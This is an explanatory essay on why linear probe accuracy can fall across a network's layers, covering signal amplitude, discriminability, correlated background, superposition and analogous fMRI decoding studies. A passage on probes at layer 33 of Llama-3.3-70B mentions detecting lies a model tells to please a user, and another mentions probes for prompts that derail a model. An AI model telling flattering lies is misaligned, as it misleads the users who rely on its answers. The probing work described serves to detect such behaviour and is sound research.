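# What a drop in linear probe accuracy says about a neural network's representation

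## What a linear probe measures, and four meanings of "strength"

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether some feature of the input, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement, can be predicted from them. Probing leaves the network unchanged, takes little compute and gives a score for every layer, so researchers often plot the score against depth or training time and treat it as a measure of how strongly the network represents the feature. The score can fall because the representation has weakened, which is the usual conclusion, but it can also fall because of several quite different changes inside the network. Some of these leave the feature's signal as large as before, or larger.

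For example, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in their overview, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B are the most predictive of whether a simple statement is true. Later in the network, they write, the information "either gets lost or can no longer be separated linearly".

Their source is *Truth is Universal*, in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose layer 12 of that model because a ratio of variances peaks there. The ratio is the variance between true and false statements divided by the variance within each group, averaged over all 4,096 coordinates of the layer. It can fall at a later layer without any drop in the accuracy of a probe trained there, if unrelated features start to vary more in directions that the probe would ignore.

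Probes trained separately on each layer suggest a milder decline. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that probe performance rose, levelled off and then fell slightly near the output. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about cities much like those used by Bürger and colleagues. True and false statements still formed clearly separate clusters at layer 25 of 32. "Lost" therefore seems too strong a word for plain facts.

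A probe's score could also fall because the gap between the activations for true and false statements shrank, or because the gap stayed the same while other variation in the activations grew. The truth signal may point in a new direction, or all activations may have shifted by a constant. Either change can make a probe trained at an earlier layer fail without necessarily affecting a newly trained one. It is also possible that nothing relevant changed in the network and that probe training worked less well at one layer than at another.

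### From text to activations

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Truth probes usually use the activation at the last token of a statement, because it can contain information from the whole statement.

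Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than replacing the vector. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call this stream the central object of the transformer in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Whatever layer 12 added is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a later layer cancelled it, but by then some eighteen other layers have added their own output. Crowding by these later outputs is therefore at least as natural an explanation as erasure for a late drop in the truth probe's accuracy.

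The norm of an activation vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Before a layer processes the stream, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size. Classic layer normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. This changes only the copy that enters the layer, not the stream itself. A probe trained on the raw stream therefore works with different magnitudes from those the next layer receives.

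### Training and scoring a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block.

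Truth probes in language models do not show this steady improvement, and the training objective may well be part of the reason. An image classifier's last layer is trained to separate the same classes that the probe looks for, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) offers this explanation for a probe that predicts whether a model's code will be correct. Among the upper layers 29 to 36, the probe did best at layer 30 and slightly worse towards the end. The explanation doesn't settle whether the correctness signal shrank or other things in the representation grew.

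Alain and Bengio also insisted that a probe does not measure information. Their probes improved with depth, even though no layer as a whole can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. The information had become easier for a linear classifier to use. Likewise, a drop in probe accuracy does not prove that any information has been lost.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, stores the activations x at one layer, and looks for weights w and an offset c that make the score w · x + c high for one class and low for the other. Researchers usually use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and c until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, the probe can separate its training data perfectly even if the labels are random.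 Therefore, only held-out accuracy, measured on examples not used in training, is informative.

Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements and tested on 478. Aiersilan held out a fifth of 400 items, which left 80 for testing. With 80 test items, an accuracy of 82 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so a two-point drop from one layer to the next may be noise.

Accuracy also depends on where the probe puts its cut-off. Another common score, the AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. On a set of synthetic true and false statements, Aiersilan's best linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of only 93 per cent. The probe scored almost every true statement above every false one, but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

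Chance level is the accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing. With two equally common classes, it is 50 per cent. If nine in ten examples belong to one class, a probe that always predicts that class scores 90 per cent, which is why *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots a majority baseline beside each accuracy curve.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimates chance accuracy empirically, by retraining its probe 200 times on shuffled labels. The probe detects prompts that derail a model of 70 billion parameters, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the two classes) levels off at 0.83 to 0.87. As a stricter control, the paper uses an identical probe on a far smaller model that never produced the derailed responses. That probe still reached 0.72, so a good part of the score above 0.50 came from the prompts themselves. A drop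 from 0.87 to 0.80 would therefore remove nearly half of the original probe's margin over the control.

### A model of one activation

One equation is enough to keep the possible causes of a drop apart:

x = m + y · (Δ/2) · u + b

Here x is the activation and m is the common mean, midway between the two class means. The label y is +1 for one class (true statements, say) and −1 for the other. The unit vector u is the feature direction, and Δ is the signal amplitude, the distance between the two class means. The last term, b, is the background variation from topic, grammar, sentence length and every other feature the network represents. It averages zero within each class, and its standard deviation along a given direction is σ.

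Bürger and colleagues fitted a similar equation to their activations, with a separate mean for each topic and an extra term for a second truth direction, whose sign flips when the statement contains a "not". A single u is therefore a simplification. The relative importance of the two directions also changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38 per cent and the general one about 10. At layer 12, each explained roughly a third, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more than the other. A probe trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 therefore scored near 1 on its own test set but near 0 on negated statements, classifying true ones as false and false ones as true.

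### Four meanings of "strength"

Researchers who call a representation strong or weak may have any of four quantities in mind.

One meaning of "strength" is the signal amplitude Δ, the raw distance between the class means. *CLUE* (2025) judges a model's solution to a problem by its distance from the average correct and the average incorrect solution. The distance between these two averages grows with depth, which the paper takes to indicate stronger correctness signals in deeper layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) similarly measures the separation between true and false for a single statement, as the length of the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion. Neither measure accounts for how widely the activations scatter around the points being compared.

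Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the amplitude divided by the background variation along the probe's direction. When the probe points along u, d′ = Δ/σ. Otherwise, the numerator is only the part of Δ that lies along the probe's direction.

Others use "strength" to mean the label's share of the total variance. When the classes are equally common, the label contributes (Δ/2)² to the variance of the activations, and dividing this by the variance summed over all coordinates gives the share. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 using a ratio of this kind, which compares the truth signal with variation in every coordinate, not only along the direction a probe would use.

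Finally, strength can mean influence, or how much the network's output changes when the signal changes. A probe cannot measure this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* states that a probe shows that information is present, not that it drives the behaviour. Adarsh and colleagues checked whether the length of their truth vectors correlated with changes in the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". They found correlations in some models and datasets but no consistent pattern. Measuring influence requires intervening on the activations.

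An example with invented numbers shows how much the four meanings of "strength" can differ. Suppose one layer represents two unrelated features, the formality of a sentence and its tense, along perpendicular directions. The class means for formality are 10 units apart, and the background variation along that direction is also 10. For tense, the means are 2 units apart and the background variation is 0.5. The total variance of the layer is 1,000. Later layers raise the score of some candidate next word by 0.3 for every unit along the formality direction and do not use the tense direction.

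| | Formality | Tense | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal amplitude (Δ) | 10 | 2 | Formality |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1 | 4 | Tense |
| Share of total variance | 2.5% | 0.1% | Formality |
| Influence on the word's score | 3 | 0 | Formality |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 69% | 98% | Tense |

The accuracies assume bell-shaped background variation that is uncorrelated between directions. Formality is stronger by three of the four measures, and tense is stronger only by probe accuracy. Ranking the two features' influence by probe accuracy would therefore reverse their order. Amplitude and variance share always rank features the same way within a layer, because each feature's variance is divided by the same total, but they can disagree when comparing layers with different totals.

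Accuracy follows discriminability because the probe errs whenever background variation carries an activation across the decision boundary. The best boundary is midway between the class means, Δ/2 from each, so the error rate depends on the size of σ relative to Δ. If both grow tenfold, the probe misclassifies exactly the same examples, but if σ alone doubles, it makes more errors even though the signal is unchanged.

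Aiersilan's measurements fit this. He tracked probe scores, the distance between the class means, the spread within each class, and the ratio of distance to spread. Distance grew faster than spread through the early layers, so the ratio rose. It levelled off at about the depth where the probes did best. The ratio is only a rough proxy for d′ because it uses the spread in all directions.

Near 100 per cent, accuracy changes little even when d′ increases a lot. At a d′ of 6, the best probe is already right about 99.9 per cent of the time, so doubling d′ barely improves accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports an example from probes for 164 features at three points in a model's training. Median accuracy was 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999, while the median margin, which measures how far the scores lie from the boundary, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

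## How accuracy depends on signal amplitude and background variation

The accuracies in the example of formality and tense, 69 and 98 per cent, come from one formula:

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

It applies to the best linear probe when the two classes are equally common and the background variation is Gaussian (bell-shaped along every direction) with the same spread in both classes. Real activations meet these conditions only roughly.

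### Deriving the formula

Suppose the probe's weight vector w has length 1 and points along the feature direction u. The scores w · x + c then form two bell curves, one for each class, with centres Δ apart and standard deviation σ. The best cut-off lies midway between the centres, where the curves cross.

The probe misclassifies a positive example if background variation lowers its score by more than Δ/2. That distance is (Δ/2)/σ, or d′/2, standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(2) = 0.977. The probe therefore correctly classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of the positive examples and, by symmetry, the same share of the negative ones.

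The AUROC compares the scores of two random examples, one from each class. The scores differ by Δ on average, and the difference has variance 2σ² because both examples contribute background variation, so AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves this formula and allows the classes to have different variances, in which case σ² is their average.

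Take a signal amplitude of 2 and a background standard deviation of 1:

| | Δ | σ | d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| Amplitude halved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 |
| Background doubled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 |
| Both halved | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 |

A researcher who sees accuracy fall from 84 to 69 per cent cannot tell from this alone whether the signal shrank or the background variation grew. Switching to AUROC doesn't help, since it depends on the same ratio of signal amplitude to background variation. Accuracy can also stay the same when the signal shrinks, as in the last row, where the amplitude is halved and accuracy is unchanged.

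A researcher has to measure Δ and σ separately to tell these cases apart. *Calibrated concept profiles* does this for single neurons. It expresses a neuron's response to a programming construct in units of that neuron's ordinary spread, but also keeps the raw response because the spread changes during training.

### Saturation

The same proportional drop in d′ lowers accuracy by very different amounts depending on the initial d′. When d′ falls from 8 to 4, accuracy falls about 2 points, from 99.997 to 97.7 per cent. When d′ falls from 2 to 1, accuracy falls 15 points. A feature whose accuracy drops by 2 points may therefore have lost as large a fraction of its amplitude as one whose accuracy drops by 15.

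Converting accuracy back into d′ removes this distortion in principle, but the conversion is unreliable near 100 per cent accuracy because there are too few errors to estimate d′ precisely. A perfect score on 80 test items, the size of Aiersilan's test set, is compatible at the 95 per cent confidence level with any d′ above about 3.6.

Animal behaviour can saturate too. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) reanalysed recordings from mice that had already mastered an odour task. Over 18 more days of training, the animals' near-perfect behaviour stayed the same, but their neural responses to the target odour and to other odours kept moving apart.

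### Correlated background

So far the probe has used a single direction. In a representation with thousands of coordinates, the background in one direction may be correlated with the background in another, and a probe can use this correlation.

The covariance matrix Σ describes the background. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates within a class, and its other entries measure how far each pair of coordinates varies together. Write δ for the vector Δu, which runs from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class. For a probe with weights w, the mean scores of the classes differ by wᵀδ (another way of writing the dot product w · δ), and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. Therefore

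d′(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. They give

d′² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte give a textbook proof that builds on Ronald Fisher's 1936 work. They first rescale the space so that the background has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the rescaled space, only the distance between the means matters, so the best probe points straight from one mean to the other. The squared distance between them in this space is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which reduces to (Δ/σ)² if the background has the same standard deviation σ in every direction and no correlations before rescaling.

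Under the Gaussian assumption, no non-linear classifier can improve on this probe. The best classifier compares the probability densities of the two classes at x, and the logarithm of their ratio is δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m), which is linear in x.

An example with two coordinates, p and q, shows how much correlations can matter. Each has a background standard deviation of 1, and the class means differ by 1 in p but not at all in q. If the backgrounds of p and q are uncorrelated, q does not help the probe, so d′ is 1 and accuracy is 69 per cent.

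Now suppose the backgrounds in p and q have a correlation of 0.9. q still contains no signal, but it predicts most of the background in p. Subtracting 0.9q from p leaves the signal at 1 and reduces the background variance from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The standard deviation is now 0.436, so d′ rises to 2.29 and accuracy to 87 per cent.

Accuracy would also drop if the correlation between coordinates were present in one layer and absent from the next. The best probe's accuracy would fall from 87 to 69 per cent, but measuring the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the change, because each coordinate's amplitude and spread would stay the same.

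Correlations also explain why some added background is harmless. Suppose d′ is 2, with equal background in all directions, and a later layer adds a new feature with very large variance. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to the signal, a refitted probe is just as accurate as before. If the angle between them is θ, the probe can still use the part of the signal perpendicular to the feature, so d′ cannot fall below 2 sin θ. This lower bound is 1.73 at 60 degrees, or 81 per cent accuracy, and 1.41 at 45 degrees, or 76 per cent.

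Amplitude alone therefore sets only wide limits on accuracy. For two classes, d′ lies between Δ divided by the largest background standard deviation in any direction and Δ divided by the smallest. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove similar bounds for more than two classes and find that networks trained on the same text can differ greatly within those bounds.

Researchers trained probes to read the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999 from the representations of models with about 300 million parameters. They measured amplitude by the strength of patterns that repeat every ten numbers, which is proportional to the squared spread of the ten class means. These patterns were stronger in an LSTM, an older recurrent design, than in a transformer. Yet the LSTM's probe scored at chance, while the transformer's scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

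Along the best direction, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. With two classes, this ratio equals d′²/4, so a hundredfold difference would correspond to a tenfold difference in d′. The LSTM had the larger signal, but the within-class variation was also large in the directions that carried it.

### Why the best probe is blind to scale

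Suppose the network replaces every activation x by x′ = Ax + h, where A is any invertible matrix and h is a constant vector. The difference between the class means becomes Aδ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The new d′² is

(Aδ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Aδ) = δᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A δ = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

which is the old one. The result also holds without the Gaussian assumption. A probe with weights w on the old activations has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The two give every example the same score, apart from a constant that the offset can absorb. The best achievable linear accuracy must therefore be the same before and after.

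Multiplying all activations by 100 or by 0.01 does not change the accuracy of the best refitted probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that such a factor scales the signal and the interference from other features equally. A layer could also shrink everything along the feature direction to a hundredth, signal and background together, and leave all other directions alone. The signal amplitude would fall by 99 per cent, but the best refitted probe would be just as accurate.

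This guarantee doesn't apply to a frozen probe, because its weights stay fixed, or to a regularised probe, because its penalty on large weights depends on the units of the activations. The proof also doesn't cover a layer that adds new variation, for instance by writing more features into the residual stream. Such a layer changes Σ without a matching change in δ, so d′ can fall.

### Comparing two probes

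Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This treats every coordinate as equally important, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test data:

similarity = w₁ᵀ Σₜ w₂ / (√(w₁ᵀ Σₜ w₁) · √(w₂ᵀ Σₜ w₂))

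Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σₜ is the covariance of all test activations, computed over both classes together so that it includes the difference between their means. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores across the test examples, so two probes with quite different weights count as similar if they score the examples similarly.

The paper's probes used activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect several kinds of false statement, as well as lies told to please a user. Each probe was trained on one dataset and also tested on the others. The Mahalanobis similarity between that probe and one trained on the test dataset accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. The layer has 8,192 coordinates, but the activations varied in effectively fewer than 100 dimensions, so most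 of a probe's weights could differ without much effect on its scores.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to 24 datasets, three models and several layers. The share of variation explained was above 93 per cent in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 per cent.

They also worked out why the relationship is nearly a straight line. If the probe trained on the new data is almost perfect, its scores are effectively the labels. The similarity is then the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels, which is s/√(4 + s²), where s is the old probe's d′ on the new data. At s = 1 the similarity is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. Similarity and AUROC both level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line.

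One of their checks, which bears directly on the example of p and q, shows that background correlations strongly affect what a probe can do in real models. When they kept the variance of each coordinate but discarded all correlations between coordinates, the share of variation explained fell from 94 to 0.2 per cent on general language tasks, and from 98 to 44 per cent on the truth datasets at layer 33.

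The straight-line relationship also weakened, to 79 per cent, when the reference probe used δ, the difference between the class means, instead of the optimal Σ⁻¹δ. The difference between means is still commonly used for steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable where the two classes were better separated along this direction. This correlation across datasets is weak evidence of a connection between how well a direction separates the classes and how much it influences the model's behaviour.

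Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's estimates of the best possible d′, which range from 22 to 2,725, need more caution. Even a d′ of 22 would mean fewer than one error in 10²⁷ examples, while an AUROC of 0.95, which all their probes exceeded on their own tasks, requires a d′ of only 2.3. The estimates come from training sets of at most about 2,000 examples, in layers with thousands of coordinates. This leaves the estimated covariance with many directions that have almost no spread, which greatly inflates d′. The fit between similarity and AUROC is more reliable, because they measured AUROC on the half of the data they didn't train on.

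### Many features in few dimensions

Much of the background for one feature presumably comes from other features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent far more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap a little. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the value of feature i in a text and aᵢ is its representation vector. A probe with weights bᵢ then gives

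bᵢ · x = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

The sum over other features is interference, which acts as background variation. To keep it small, the probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but it does not have to point along its own feature's vector. In one illustration, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the cat probe still reads its feature perfectly because it is perpendicular to the happy vector.

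A feature's representation direction can be almost perpendicular to the direction of the probe that reads it out. The proof starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, each serving as both the representation vector and the probe vector for one feature. It then adds one long vector to every representation vector and another long vector, perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. The readouts barely change, because the added vectors contribute almost nothing to the dot product of any representation vector with any probe vector. But if the added vectors have length 10, each feature's representation and probe directions are about 89 degrees apart.

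A feature's representation and probe vectors can point in very different directions only if they are long. If none of these vectors is longer than γ and every readout is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a feature's two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². For small ε, the directions must nearly coincide when γ is 1, but the bound falls to about 0.01 when γ is 10. A probe's weights are therefore an unreliable guide to where the signal lies, and it is better to measure signal amplitude between the class means than along the probe.

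Suppose a network has m features, of which at most k are active in any text. Garg and colleagues show that if linear probes must read every feature correctly in every possible combination, the number of coordinates needed grows almost as fast as k². Non-linear decoders need only about k log(m/k) coordinates. Vompa shows that linear probes also need only about k log m if feature directions are chosen at random and the probes only have to work with high probability for a given set of active features.

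For 100,000 features with 20 active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's bound requires about 2,700 coordinates, while the worst-case construction by Garg and colleagues requires about 88,000. A model with 4,096 coordinates could therefore support good probes on typical texts but fail on unlucky combinations of features. Accuracy may then fall simply because a new test set contains more of those combinations.

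If all features have the same size and random directions, k active features in a layer with n coordinates produce interference with a variance of about k/n relative to a signal of 1, so d′ is about √(n/k). With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 active features, d′ is 2 and accuracy is 84 per cent. If later layers raised the number of active features to 4,096, accuracy would fall to 69 per cent even if the probed feature's amplitude stayed the same. Real features differ in size and are not arranged at random, so these numbers are only illustrative.

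### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The formulas require the scores, but not the activations, to follow a bell curve. Each score is a sum of contributions from thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. In Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's data, skewness (a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a bell curve) was within ±0.5 in 73 per cent of cases, and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) was within ±1 of the bell curve's value in 79 per cent. Most of the heavy-tailed cases came from the dataset of lies told to please a user.

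Unequal spreads alone make the accuracy formula wrong. If two classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, d′ is 0 and the formula predicts 50 per cent accuracy. But a single well-placed cut-off achieves 62 per cent accuracy, because high scores come mostly from the wider class.

When classes are skewed, a linear classifier can be highly accurate even if d′ is 0. Suppose scores in one class are −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, while scores in the other are +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0 and the variances are equal, so d′ is 0, but a cut-off at 0 classifies 90 per cent of examples correctly. Fu and colleagues state that no linear probe can beat chance when the class means coincide. That is true of logistic regression, whose training loss is then lowest with all weights at zero, but not of linear classifiers in general.

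Linear accuracy can also be near chance when the information is fully present. In a construction by Fu and colleagues, each number from 0 to 999 has a single coordinate, equal to 5 times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. With B = 0.03, the numbers form ten separate groups along the line, one for each last digit. With any B above 45, the numbers lie in their natural order, so the last digit cycles repeatedly from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy in this second case cannot exceed 10.9 per cent. The distances between the class means are the same in both cases, and a non-linear classifier could identify every last digit correctly in either.

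*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes superposed features that a linear decoder can recover almost completely from those that need a non-linear decoder. In an example of the second kind from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), two independent on-off features share one coordinate. The coordinate is +1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both or neither are on. Even when both features are rare, a linear decoder explains at most half of either feature's variance, while a decoder that sets negative values to zero explains nearly all of it.

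The limit applies to a probe that predicts the feature's value, as in linear regression. A linear classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 detects the +1 feature correctly except when both features are on, which happens for one input in 400 if each is on 5 per cent of the time. The same representation can therefore have an explained variance of about half and almost perfect accuracy.

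## The same problem in brain imaging, where it was measured first

Neuroscientists were training linear classifiers on brain scans by 2005, about a decade before Alain and Bengio introduced probes for neural networks. The neuroscientists often compared classifier accuracy between brain areas, much as AI researchers now compare probe accuracy between layers.

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen levels (the BOLD signal), an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, a classifier predicts what a person is seeing from the pattern of responses across voxels. Each voxel corresponds to one coordinate of an activation vector.

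### Varying the contrast of a grating

Smith, Kosillo and Williams (2011), in *The confounding effect of response amplitude on MVPA performance measures*, tested whether accuracy changes with the size of the brain's response when neurons' selectivity stays the same. Five volunteers watched flickering striped patterns tilted 45 degrees left or right. The stripes were shown at five contrasts between 1 and 100 per cent, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

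At each contrast, the two orientations alternated over 30 blocks of 16 seconds. The researchers used about 500 voxels in the primary visual cortex (V1) to train a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They trained it on 24 blocks, tested it on the other six, and repeated this until every block had been tested once. This gives 150 test decisions per contrast across the five volunteers, so an average accuracy of 75 per cent would have a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points.

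These scans had no blank periods to serve as a baseline, so the researchers measured response amplitude in a separate experiment with the same volunteers. Each grating appeared for 2 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 7 to 13 seconds, and they defined amplitude as the percentage change in signal from baseline. They also tried to decode orientation from this second dataset, but accuracy was at chance because it had too few examples at each contrast.

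Accuracy and amplitude in V1 both rose roughly in line with the logarithm of contrast. The results were similar in three later visual areas, V2, V3 and V3A.

Smith and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to response amplitude because earlier recordings had shown that contrast hardly affects selectivity. A neuron in V1 responds to a range of orientations around its preferred one, and the width of this range stays nearly the same as contrast changes. If the neurons are equally selective at every contrast, the classifier probably does worse at low contrast because the responses are weaker while the noise stays the same.

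More neurons may also respond as contrast increases, which would add information about orientation without any change in tuning. The paper says this could contribute but probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because accuracy kept rising at high contrast, where nearly all neurons should already be active.

They fitted a power function to the results:

accuracy = 102 × amplitude^0.2

Accuracy is in per cent here, and amplitude is in per cent signal change. Halving the amplitude multiplies accuracy by 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87, so an accuracy of 90 per cent would fall to about 78 per cent.

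The formula only works within the measured range. At zero amplitude it predicts 0 per cent accuracy, whereas guessing would give 50. Its predictions fall below chance at amplitudes under about 0.03 per cent and exceed 100 per cent at amplitudes above about 0.9 per cent. The formula Φ(d′/2) has the right limits at both ends, but because it saturates, the accuracy lost by halving the signal depends on the starting point. The exponent of 0.2 therefore describes these data, and there is no reason to expect it in a neural network. The paper calls its point "fundamentally a qualitative one".

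They apply it to two well-known studies from 2005 in which orientation was easiest to decode from V1 and hardest from V3. Recordings from macaques show that neurons in V2 and V3 are still highly selective for orientation, so the drop in accuracy need not mean that orientation coding gets weaker along the visual pathway. The typical response in V3 is little more than half that in V1, which may be enough to explain the drop. A decline in probe accuracy across a network's layers could also be mistaken for weaker coding.

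The authors recommend comparing accuracies only when response amplitudes are similar or after correcting for the difference, but did not develop a full correction. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* (Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard, 2014) adds that matching amplitudes may not be enough, because the signal-to-noise ratio can still differ.

### Mean response and the difference between classes

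"Amplitude" in this experiment means the average response to both gratings, relative to a blank screen. This differs from the signal amplitude Δ, which is the distance between the responses to the two gratings. In the equation for a single activation, the average response is part of the common mean m, which does not help a classifier. The average response predicts accuracy only if Δ grows with it, as it would if higher contrast multiplied every neuron's response by the same factor.

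Response amplitude and decoding accuracy did seem to be related in *Relationship between BOLD amplitude and pattern classification of orientation-selective activity* (Tong et al., 2012). One experiment varied the contrast of gratings (4, 20 or 100 per cent), and a second varied the fineness of the stripes. In both, the average response of a brain area was a good predictor of how reliably a classifier could decode orientation from it. A simple simulation of voxels containing orientation-selective neurons gave similar results. Decoding also worked better in people whose BOLD responses had a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

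The average response and the class difference are easier to tell apart in memory tasks. *Decoupling of BOLD amplitude and pattern classification of orientation-selective activity* (2018) reanalysed scans of 24 people who imagined a grating or held one in memory. The overall response of the visual cortex was low, but a classifier could still decode the orientation. When the researchers grouped voxels by preferred orientation, they found a small but reliable difference between responses to preferred and non-preferred gratings. The classifier's accuracy rose and fell with this difference over time. Much of the large response to a visible grating may therefore be unrelated to its orientation.

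Average response and decoding accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Kok, Jehee and de Lange (2012), in *Less Is More*, found that gratings with an expected orientation produced a smaller response in V1 than unexpected ones, but their orientation was easier to decode.

Vizioli, De Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Multivoxel Pattern of Blood Oxygen Level Dependent Activity*, report another exception, this time between layers of the cortex. They reanalysed 7-tesla scans of four people looking at three visual scenes. The voxels were only 0.8 millimetres wide, so they could train separate classifiers at six depths within V1. The average response was largest near the surface of the brain, where big veins amplify the BOLD signal, but accuracy peaked in the middle depths. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with the average response, or with the difference in average response between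 scenes.

This is only modest evidence that amplitude doesn't matter. With six depths, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Three of the four participants also had far fewer voxels in the outermost depth than in the innermost (42 against 194 in one case), which could have lowered accuracy near the surface. Averaging over voxels can also hide the class difference. If one scene raises the response in half the voxels and lowers it equally in the rest, the average stays the same even though the patterns are far apart.

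Vizioli and colleagues think large veins affect classifiers less than averages, but they also consider it plausible that the veins add noise near the surface. In that case σ would have increased along with the response, and accuracy would not necessarily have changed with amplitude.

BOLD amplitude may also miss part of the signal. In *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing*, a classifier using only the delay of each voxel's response distinguished visual patterns with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.61 for one using only amplitude.

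### Correlated noise

Accuracy in brain decoding depends on how the noise is correlated, as it did in the example of p and q. Neuroscientists use the term "noise correlation" for the tendency of two voxels or neurons to fluctuate together for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Noise correlations correspond to the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ.

Suppose one voxel responds more to faces and another more to scenes. The class means differ by 1 in each voxel, in opposite directions, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent, d′ is 1.41 and the best classifier is right 76 per cent of the time. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, subtracting one voxel from the other cancels some of the noise but keeps the signal, so d′ rises to 2 and accuracy to 84 per cent.

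If both voxels prefer faces, the same correlation lowers accuracy to 72 per cent, because the classifier has to add their responses, which also adds the shared noise.

Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues (2017), in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, looked for the beneficial effect in scans of 17 people. They identified one group of voxels that responded more strongly to faces and another that responded more strongly to scenes. They then used scans of the same people at rest to measure how strongly each voxel's activity correlated with that of voxels in the other group. They trained classifiers on separate scans to distinguish faces, scenes and blank periods. Classifiers using the 1 per cent of voxels with the highest correlations were more accurate than those using the 1 per cent with the lowest. The advantage remained with larger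 groups of voxels and without regularisation.

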